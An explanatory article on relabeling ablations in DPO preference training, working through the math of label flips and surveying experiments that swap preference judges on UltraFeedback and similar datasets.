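# Relabeling ablations: retraining on the same prompts and responses with a different preference judge

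## How a relabeling ablation works

Many chatbots get part of their behavior from preference data: stored pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response marked as the better. Somebody or something has to place those marks. In UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset of this kind, it was GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. A relabeling ablation is an experiment on that choice. The experimenter keeps the prompts and the responses, has a different judge decide which responses are better, and trains the model again on the new labels. If another judge's labels replaced GPT-4's, would the retrained model behave differently? ("Ablation" is the machine-learning term for changing or removing one part of a system to find out what the part was doing. A "judge" is whatever decides which response is better: a prompted language model, a scoring model, a human rater or a fixed rule.)

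Preference judges often disagree. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with a given student 59.7% of the time on average, and any two students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. Ties were allowed, so guessing would have scored 33%. A new judge will therefore change many labels, but the trained model may not change much, since the disagreements may fall mostly on pairs of about equal quality.

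### Learning from preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. Preference training shifts those probabilities toward the responses that the judge marked as better. It usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The model being trained is called the policy.

To turn marks into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical quality $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

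$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the judge prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

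The older method first trains a reward model, a network that estimates $r$ from a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula above. The policy then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy.

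Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result: for any reward, the policy that best trades reward against drift satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability which that policy gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model (normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training), $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the drift penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the probabilities of stored texts.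 For each response, let

$$s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

measure how much more probable the policy $\pi_\theta$ makes it than the reference model does ($\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters). The loss on one preference pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for "win") and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "lose"). Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of this loss over all the pairs as small as possible. The method goes by the initials DPO.

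*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) uses DPO to train a small chat model of the same name. For each pair of responses, the training loop computes the probabilities of both under the reference model and then under the policy, calculates the loss, and updates the policy before moving on to the next pair.

The judge affects this formula only by deciding which text is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. Its scores do not appear, so a judge that rates two responses 9 and 8 produces the same training pair as one that rates them 9 and 1. The policy also generates no text during DPO training. Anyone who has the stored texts can therefore change the labels and retrain, which makes relabeling ablations fairly easy to run.

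### UltraFeedback and its pairs

To build UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. The prompts included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, harder rewrites of simple instructions, and questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and had each write a response. They wanted the responses to vary widely in quality and style, without any one style being correlated with high quality. A model later trained on UltraFeedback has usually written none of these responses, so they are off-policy (an on-policy response is one that the model being trained wrote itself).

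GPT-4 then judged the responses twice. In one pass it received all four responses to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written definitions of each rating. In the other pass it received one response at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Each response therefore has two GPT-4 scores, the mean of its four aspect ratings and the overall score, and these do not always agree.

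DPO trains on pairs, so the four scored responses to each prompt have to be reduced to two. Many later projects adopted Tunstall and colleagues' conversion, known as the binarized version. It uses the top-scoring response as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. Tunstall and colleagues picked at random, rather than taking the worst response, to increase diversity and make the training task harder. They describe the top response as the one with the highest mean score, but He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *SP²DPO* that the released files use the overall score, and count 61,135 training pairs in them.

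Argilla, a maker of data-labeling tools, looked through the highest-rated chosen responses and found some with an overall score of 10 next to a scathing critique. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and used the aspect ratings instead for its own version of the dataset. GPT-4 was the judge in both versions, but switching from its overall scores to its aspect ratings changed which texts became training data.

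### The procedure

1. Freeze the preference pool, meaning the stored prompts with two or more responses each. Nobody adds or rewrites a response after this point.
2. Have the new judge score or compare the stored responses.
3. Form preference pairs from the new labels. The experimenter can keep the old pairs and update only the marks, or let the new scores decide which responses to pair.
4. Retrain from the same checkpoint (the same saved copy of the model's parameters) with the same settings as the run on the old labels.
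5. Compare the two trained policies. The evaluator, which is the model, person or test that scores them, is a separate role from the judge, though the same language model sometimes fills both.

The training settings need to stay the same when the judge changes, because settings alone can change results a lot. An experimenter who swapped the judge and retuned $\beta$ in the same run could not tell which change had moved the score. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on binarized UltraFeedback and varied only $\beta$. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The score was 14.03 with $\beta$ at 0.1, 16.25 at 0.01, and 12.36 at 0.005. A second model stopped producing usable text at 0.005. *Tulu 3* (2024),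 which describes an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a wider spread for a variant of DPO that corrects for response length. Models trained with it on UltraFeedback averaged from 46.8 to 57.3 across a set of tests, depending on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data. The starting model, before this training, averaged 55.7.

### One prompt, two judges

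An invented example illustrates the choice in step 3. The prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", and it has four stored responses. The detail judge favors long, well-organized answers, while the accuracy judge ranks answers mainly by whether they are right.

| Response | Detail judge | Accuracy judge |
|---|---|---|
| A: two correct sentences about air scattering sunlight | 6 | 9 |
| B: a tidy full page explaining that the sky reflects the sea | 9 | 3 |
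| C: a vague remark about sunlight and the atmosphere | 4 | 6 |
| D: one line insisting that the sky is green | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the detail judge made the original labels. Under the binarized rule, B is the chosen response, and the rejected response is picked at random from A, C and D. If C is picked, the training pair is B over C.

In strict relabeling, B and C stay paired when the accuracy judge replaces the original judge, and only their labels can change. The accuracy judge rates C above B, so the pair becomes C over B. Response A scores highest of the four with the new judge, but it stays out of training because it was never in the pair. If D had originally been drawn instead of C, changing the judge would have had no effect, since both judges rate B above D.

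In pair rebuilding, the experimenter applies the whole rule again to the new scores. A becomes the chosen response, and the rejected one is drawn again at random from B, C and D. If that draw is D, the new pair is A over D, which shares no text with the first run's B over C. When both runs draw the rejected response at random, the old and new pairs contain the same two texts only one time in nine. Some of this change comes from the random draw rather than the new judge. Rerunning the rule on the detail judge's own scores with a new draw would replace the rejected response two times in three.

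Strict relabeling keeps every training text the same, so any difference between the two policies beyond ordinary run-to-run noise must come from the preference labels that the new judge reversed. After pair rebuilding, a difference may come from the labels or from the new texts, so the result measures the combined effect of the judge and the pairing rule.

In strict relabeling, the flip rate measures how much the judge swap changed the labels. It is the share of fixed pairs on which the two judges choose different responses. It can be computed without retraining, but it does not by itself determine how the reversed pairs will affect the trained policy. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference abstract, re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three scorers built from reward models. Compared with the original labels, two general-purpose scorers had flip rates of 27.0% and 25.4%. A scorer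 trained only to rate safety had a flip rate of 54.8%, so strict relabeling with it would reverse more than half of the pairs.

### Pairing rules in use

The binarized rule is one of several pairing rules, which differ in how much the judge influences which texts are used in training. Tulu 3's pipeline takes the response with the highest mean aspect rating as the chosen one and draws the rejected one from those with a lower mean. Its developers compared five language-model judges on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses. Under that pairing rule, each judge could have selected different texts for training.

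*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, a November 2026 paper that still trains on UltraFeedback, selects pairs with a threshold rule. It accepts a response as chosen only if its average rating is five, accepts a response as rejected only if it scores at least two points lower, and keeps every pair that qualifies. Under this rule, a judge that seldom gives fives would shrink the dataset, because a prompt with no response averaging five would drop out.

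In other designs, the judge doesn't affect which responses are paired. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which studies how to pick informative pairs, selects two responses before the judge labels them. Another judge can then strictly relabel the saved pairs. Another option is to label every pair among a prompt's responses, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes as common practice, alongside labeling just one. Four responses make six pairs, and if all six go into training, the texts are the same whichever judge labels them. A new judge can only reverse labels or declare ties, which the experimenter has to break or drop in the same way for both judges.

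Reusing the same responses is an inefficient way to improve a model in ordinary training. When Tulu 3's developers expanded UltraFeedback from about 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by adding combinations of the same four responses, average performance barely changed. In an ablation, the extra computing makes it possible to compare models trained on the same texts.

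## How a changed label changes the trained model

In strict relabeling, a new judge can only reverse labels, and the DPO loss is simple enough that we can use a little algebra to work out how a reversal changes the policy.

### The first training step

Put the two responses of each stored pair in a fixed order, $y_1$ and $y_2$, that has nothing to do with any judge. Let $z$ be $+1$ if the judge chooses $y_1$ and $-1$ if it chooses $y_2$, and let

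$$h = s_\theta(y_1) - s_\theta(y_2)$$

be the policy's margin on the pair, meaning how much more training has raised the log-probability of $y_1$ than that of $y_2$. The DPO loss becomes

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(z\beta h)$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of this loss, which is

$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\, z\, \sigma(-z\beta h)\, \nabla h$$

Here $\nabla h$ is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the probability of $y_1$ relative to that of $y_2$. The judge's label determines whether training moves the policy along that direction or against it. The factor $\sigma(-z\beta h)$, a number between 0 and 1, is the pair's weight. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $h$ is 0 and the weight is one half for every pair.

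Now take two judges, A and B, and average the starting gradient over the same $n$ pairs. The difference between the two averages is

$$\bar g_A - \bar g_B = -\frac{\beta}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_{A,i} - z_{B,i})\,\nabla h_i = -\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{flipped}} z_{A,i}\,\nabla h_i$$

The difference $z_A - z_B$ is $+2$ or $-2$ where the judges disagree and 0 where they agree, so pairs they agree on drop out. Flipping a pair's label therefore counts twice as much as deleting the pair, because it replaces a pull in one direction with an equal pull in the other.

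Suppose the judges agree on 80.5% of 10,000 pairs, the rate Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) measured in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* between GPT-4o and a rule that always picks the larger model's response. The other 1,950 pairs are flips, and at the first step only they cause the two runs to differ. After that, the agreed pairs also affect the runs differently, because the flips have given the two policies different parameters and therefore different margins.

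### Scattered flips and flips with something in common

How far 1,950 flips separate the policies depends on whether their pulls add up. Suppose judge A chose the longer response in 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs. As a rough count, each longer winner pushes the policy a little toward length and each shorter winner pushes it back, which leaves a net push of 2,000 pairs. Two possible replacements for A have the same flip rate and very different effects:

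| Judge | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen | Net push toward length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| B, flips at random | 5,610 | 4,390 | 1,220 |
| B, every flip favors the longer response | 7,950 | 2,050 | 5,900 |

Random flips shrink the push toward length, and toward any other feature of the texts, to 61% of what it was. If every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping, whatever the pair contains, the expected starting gradient is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the original, because each flipped pair cancels one pair whose labels agree. The policy still moves in the same direction on average, but with a weaker signal. When the flips all favor length, the push nearly triples, and the policy learns a preference for length that judge A's labels taught only weakly. The feature that the flips favor may not be visible to someone reading the pairs, since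 labels can also carry hidden traits of a judge.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) analyzes label flips in a simple model where the log-odds of a preference are a weighted sum of features. If the features are distributed symmetrically and the flips don't depend on them, flipping shrinks the learned weights but keeps their proportions. Flips that depend on the features can change the direction of the weight vector, even when only a minority of labels flip.

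In simulations that reversed 10% to 40% of labels, the weights learned by plain DPO were off by an average angle of 0.38 radians when the flips were random and 0.59 when they were tied to an irrelevant feature. With correct labels, the angle was about 0.15 in both settings. Random flips therefore also did some harm to the direction of the weights, as expected with limited data, where the flips never cancel exactly.

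### Judges that do not always give the same answer

A human rater, or a language model sampled with some randomness, may choose differently when asked again. Say a judge chooses $y_1$ with probability $p$. As the policy comes to favor $y_1$, the weights shift. Another mark for $y_1$ now pulls weakly, while a mark for $y_2$ pulls hard, and the ratio between the two pulls is $e^{\beta h}$. They balance when $p\,\sigma(-\beta h) = (1-p)\,\sigma(\beta h)$, which gives

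$$\beta h = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With unlimited labels and a policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the optimal $\beta h$ is the log-odds of the judge's preference. If the judge prefers $y_1$ 80% of the time, four labels favor $y_1$ for every one that favors the other response. Training therefore settles where a label against $y_1$ produces a gradient four times as large as a label for it.

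For that judge the ideal $\beta h$ is 1.39, and for a judge that prefers $y_1$ with 70% probability it is 0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy trained on the first judge's labels multiplies the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ by about a million relative to the reference model, and the policy trained on the second's multiplies them by about 4,800. These factors apply to whole responses. In a response of 300 tokens (the word-sized pieces that a model writes), a factor of a million comes to about 5% per token. Both policies favor $y_1$, so replacing one judge with the other changes only how strongly the policy favors it. The order would reverse only if the new judge's probability of preferring $y_1$ fell below 50%.

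Random flips act on these probabilities in a simple way. If the original judge prefers $y_1$ with probability $\eta$, the flipped labels favor it with probability

$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1\,(1-\eta)$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the chance that a mark for $y_1$ flips and $\varepsilon_1$ the chance that a mark for $y_2$ does. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses this two-rate form. When both rates are one in six, an 80% judge becomes exactly a 70% judge. Equal rates below one half can never reverse a preference.

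Flipping labels at unequal rates can reverse which response is preferred. Suppose 10% of the labels favoring the longer response flip, and 30% of those favoring the shorter one. If the original judge was evenly split on a pair, the new labels favor the longer response 60% of the time. If the original labels leaned 55 to 45 toward the shorter response, the new ones lean 57 to 43 toward the longer.

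Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, and a language model judge set to give its most probable answer will nearly always repeat the same label. In the formula, $p$ is then 1 or 0, and the log-odds are infinite. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. The final margin depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the effect of training on other pairs. The policy can still learn the strength of a preference from many similar pairs, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. If a judge picks the more concise answer in 80% of such pairs, the policy learns something close to an 80% preference for concision.

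Labeling each pair only once also makes the flip rate harder to interpret. If the 80% judge and the 70% judge each label a pair once, independently, they disagree 38% of the time even though both lean the same way. The 80% judge would disagree with itself 32% of the time. No analysis can fully correct for this afterwards. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to have been reversed or not, even someone who knows the true 80–20 preference will be wrong at least 20% of the time when judging from that one label whether it was reversed.

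### What the paired responses allow

In a strict relabeling, the starting gradient is always a sum of the same vectors $\nabla h_i$, and the judge's labels determine only the sign of each. Relabeling therefore can't add a contrast that no pair contains, such as one between a correct proof and a flawed one.

Geng and colleagues ran an experiment that shows this clearly, though they designed it for another purpose. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on responses containing a set number of bold section headings. The untrained model wrote an average of 5.9 such sections. After training on pairs whose preferred response had three sections and whose rejected response had two, it averaged 81.1. With the preference reversed, it averaged 1.1. When both responses had three sections, it averaged 6.1, almost the same as before training. Reversing the preference is in effect a strict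 relabeling with a flip rate of 100%, and it changed the average by 80 sections. No judge could have changed the average much by relabeling the pairs with equal counts.

No response in those pairs had more than three sections, yet the policy wrote 81. The stored responses limit which traits the labels can strengthen or weaken, but the policy can still take a trait well beyond anything in those responses.

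Changing the labels had much less effect on broad quality. In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to 50,000 prompts with those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Training the larger model to prefer its own answers raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, and training it on the reversed preference lowered the average to 63.2. Reversing every label therefore made a difference of 1.1 points. A different judge could make a larger difference, since one that compared the two answers prompt by prompt might beat a rule that always prefers the larger model. But a change of judge that flips a fifth of the labels in such a pool could easily have an effect too small to detect.

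Labels also leave the policy free on texts outside the pairs. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The dataset holds a single pair, which prefers the first response to the second. If the policy gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is

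$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right)$$

and any policy with $b = 0$ and some probability on the first response minimizes it. One such policy gives the first response 0.1 and the third, which no judge ever saw, 0.9. Reversing the label would remove the first response instead of the second and would say just as little about the third.

The example is extreme, because real training starts from a model that gives every text some probability and stops long before the minimum. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise one response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was missing from the pairs.

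### Learning from labels that are often wrong

A judge can mislabel many pairs and still improve the policy. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes by a weighted sum of their features.

In this setup, the inputs $x$ are random points in $d$ dimensions, drawn from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction. A true weight vector $\theta^*$ determines each input's correct class. A student model starts with weights $\theta_0$, and two teachers, which may both be worse than the student, have weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$. For each input, training raises the student's probability of the class that teacher $c$ predicts and lowers its probability of the class that teacher $r$ predicts. The preference label always favors teacher $c$'s prediction, so it is wrong whenever $r$ is right and $c$ is not.

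Because the inputs have no preferred direction, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. The cosine of this angle is $\alpha_0$ for the student and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the two teachers, and a higher cosine means a more accurate model. Inputs on which the teachers agree cancel out, as agreed pairs did in the comparison of two judges. On average, each training step moves the student along the difference between the teachers' weight vectors, after each is scaled to length 1.

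The theorem assumes that $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, so the chosen side is better on average, and that

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle u_0, u_\Delta \rangle > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. In the second term, $u_0$ is the part of the student's scaled weight vector that points away from the truth, and $u_\Delta$ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. Their inner product $\langle u_0, u_\Delta \rangle$ is large and positive when training would reinforce mistakes the student already makes.

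The student very probably becomes more accurate if $\kappa$ is positive, $d$ is large enough, and training uses fresh inputs in large batches with a small learning rate and stops in time. Its cosine increases by an amount of order $\kappa^2$. If training runs too long, the student takes on the teachers' errors.

When the teachers' directions are random apart from their accuracy, their errors rarely line up with the student's in high dimensions. In the paper's worked case, an 80% accurate student learns from teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student, even though many of the labels are wrong. If the teachers err independently, only the better one is right on 28% of inputs and only the worse one on 18%, so 39% of the response pairs with exactly one correct response are mislabeled.

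The assumption about random directions is the weak point for relabeling, because the second term grows when a policy that already writes too much is trained on labels from a judge that favors long answers. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, without the sigmoid or the reference model.

Language models often behave as the theorem would suggest. Geng and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks and trained it to prefer the answers of a model averaging 45.8 over those of one averaging 34.3. Its average rose to 59.3. But two of the 21 datasets they built by pairing Qwen models of different sizes lowered the score, even though the chosen answers came from the stronger model of each pair. That was the 72-billion-parameter model in both cases, paired with the 32-billion model in one and the 14-billion model in the other.

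### Training on labels corrupted on purpose

An experimenter can test the claim that random flips mostly weaken learning by reversing a known share of labels and retraining. Gao, Alon and Metzler did this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), using DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts and on assistant dialogue. A larger reward model supplied the correct labels and also evaluated the trained policy against the policy before preference training.

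When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting point with 45% of the labels wrong, but fell below it at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

The experiments tested three kinds of noise: uniform flips, flips concentrated on responses with similar rewards, and random errors added to each response's reward. At equal rates, all three did about the same harm. None of them favors responses for their length or any other feature, so the finding doesn't extend to a judge that consistently does.

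Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three random seeds per condition. They used a reward model to compare each policy with one trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means no loss in quality.

| Labels reversed at random | Win rate of plain DPO |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
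| 30% | 34.5% |

The drop appears at a flip rate of 10% and is steeper between 20% and 30%, which fits the earlier study. "Weaker learning" is therefore harmful, as random reversals alone cause a drop of about eight points at a flip rate of 20%, close to the 19.5% in the worked example.

Some of that loss comes from the way DPO uses the labels. If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, a corrected loss can subtract the expected contribution of the flipped labels and divide the difference by $1-2\varepsilon$, the factor by which random flips shrink the starting gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the correction fails at a 50% flip rate, where the divisor is zero. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the correction raised the win rate from 41.7% to 46.6% when 20% of the labels were flipped.

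The paper's own method, which gives less weight to labels that the partly trained policy contradicts, reached 53.7% at that rate and 52.8% with no added flips. It beat plain DPO on the original labels, some of which were presumably already wrong.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports similar gains for a method that treats each label as correct, reversed or a tie. Its noise test is less precise because it uses one training run per setting and a benchmark of only 80 prompts. One competing method's score rose from 55% to 65% as the flip rate went from 10% to 20%, which looks like chance.

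Their test with ties is more relevant to a change of judge, because ties are where two reasonable judges are most likely to pick different winners. They replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. As the share of ties grew from zero to 30%, their method's lead over plain DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. Plain DPO requires a winner for every pair, including ties.

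Methods of this kind depend on the policy already being mostly right, but at the start of training it does not favor either response in any pair. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each judge's reliability as training proceeds. When Cao, Xu and colleagues added known amounts of noise to copies of UltraFeedback, the estimates closely tracked the true values. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem for flipped labels that share a feature. Plain DPO learns the wrong direction, and their correction starts from that result and stays near it.

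*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how swapped labels affect reward models. It trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on 160,800 human-labeled pairs of conversations with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels swapped. Wu then used 8,552 pairs with no labels swapped to measure how often each reward model ranked the responses correctly and the average gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses.

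The gap halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a 10% swap rate, stayed above 61% through 30%, and did not reach chance until 50%.

The log-odds formula predicts this split between gap and accuracy, since equal flip rates below one half shrink preferences without reversing them. The formula also implies the gap should halve at a swap rate of 25% or lower. DeBERTa's results fit this, but Gemma's do not. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust. Training for only one pass over the data may also have left both models some way from the formula's ideal.

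Random flips can do more than weaken the signal. Wu also found that as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29, even though the flips were unrelated to length. A plausible explanation is that as the labels carried less information about quality, a bias the model already had accounted for more of its scores.

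The weaker signal also made the reward models worse at choosing responses. For each of 200 prompts, Wu used a reward model to pick the best of up to 64 candidates, then scored the pick with the model trained on clean labels. The gain over a random pick shrank as corruption grew and disappeared at 50%. The scores that the corrupted models gave their picks still rose with the number of candidates.

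Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the largest reward gaps left the signal largely intact, and DeBERTa then disagreed with its counterpart trained on clean labels on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal and raised the disagreement to 40%. This counts against the view that disagreements on close pairs hardly matter, and it conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that noise concentrated on similar responses was no worse than other noise.

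The designs change labels to different degrees, which may explain part of the conflict. Wu reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs, so the errors were perfectly consistent. Two judges that both guess on near ties would disagree on only about half of them, in no particular direction.

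## Swapping one language-model judge for another on the same responses

With real judges, the flip rate depends on which two judges are compared rather than being set in advance, and so does what the changed pairs have in common. Measuring how a swap affects the policy therefore requires training on both sets of labels. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this with five language models in *Tülu 3* to decide which one should label the preference data for their chat models.

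### Five judges on 10,000 prompts

Lambert and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, along with their stored responses. The judges were three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini) and Meta's open Llama 3.1 models with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained one policy with DPO on each judge's labels and gave every policy the same twelve tests. The table shows the average of all twelve scores and the five scores that moved most.

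| Judge | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | DROP | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 87.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 86.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 | 59.9 | 62.6 | 86.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 21.4 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 86.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 85.3 | 81.4 |

IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. DROP contains questions about a passage, which often require counting or arithmetic, and HumanEval contains tasks that require writing short Python programs. On the other seven tests, the best and worst judges differed by at most 1.2 points.

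The averages span 0.7 points. In the same project, changing only the training settings moved the average by as much as 10.5 points.

Some of the pattern looks like luck. The policy trained on Llama 70B's labels came last on HumanEval but first on HumanEval+, which uses the same programming problems with stricter checks. The larger judge did beat the smaller one in both model families, though this would happen by chance one time in four. Lambert and colleagues treated the judges as roughly equal and chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, fast and cheaper per request.

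This test used the same responses, but changing the judge probably changed how they were paired. Lambert and colleagues mention only their pipeline's usual pairing rule, which selects each pair using the judge's ratings and a random draw.

The judge test is therefore best read as a test of rebuilding the pairs, since both the labels and the training texts changed. That makes it a little more surprising that the average moved by less than a point. It also means the test can't isolate the effect of the labels.

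### GPT-4o against a rule about model size

Geng and colleagues ran a strict relabeling, which produced the 80.5% agreement rate used in the worked example on flips. Their dataset had 264,806 pairs, each with one response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The original labels followed a simple rule that the larger model's response always wins. The researchers then had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs using Tülu 3's rating method. Both training runs started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model as it was before preference training.

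| Test | Before training | Size rule | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eleven | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.2 | 69.4 | 66.5 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

Replacing GPT-4o with a rule that never reads the responses did not lower the average score. The two policies differed by 1.9 points on a typical test, but the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on five tests and the one trained on the rule's labels scored higher on six, so most of the differences canceled in the average.

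On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, training on the rule's labels raised the score by about 11 points, and training on GPT-4o's labels raised it by nearly 16. Random flips would have weakened the training and reduced the gain, so the labels GPT-4o flipped must have had something in common that improves scores on this test. This is probably because two of the four ratings GPT-4o gave each response were for truthfulness and honesty.

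On AlpacaEval 2, the result was reversed, and the policy trained on the rule's labels scored 6.2 points higher than the one trained on GPT-4o's labels. Geng and colleagues think the cause is length. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer on the AlpacaEval prompts. Language-model judges tend to favor longer responses, but AlpacaEval 2 corrects its win rates for length.

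The lengths of the stored responses support this explanation. The 3-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 709 tokens and the smaller model's 777, possibly because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. The response preferred under the size rule was therefore shorter on average, and a judge that favors longer responses would partly offset this. Comparing the two policies' win rates without the length correction would test the explanation directly. Favoritism between related models can't explain the gap, since the AlpacaEval 2 evaluator is also an OpenAI model but scored the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels lower.

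### Small judges that had seen human labels

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, relabeled pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies, without changing the prompts or responses. Three of the judges were models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each was first trained with DPO on a separate, human-labeled part of the data. It then labeled as better the response whose probability had grown by the larger factor during that training, as measured by $s_\theta$ from the DPO loss. The fourth judge, GPT-4, was given only a prompt, without this training.

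A large separate reward model evaluated the resulting policies, which all had 1.3 billion parameters. The mean reward was 4.84 with labels from the 125-million-parameter judge, 4.78 with the 1.3-billion judge, 4.91 with the 8-billion judge and 4.52 with GPT-4. Roughly doubling the size of the policy while keeping the smallest judge raised the reward from 4.84 to 5.59, about twice the difference between the best and worst judges.

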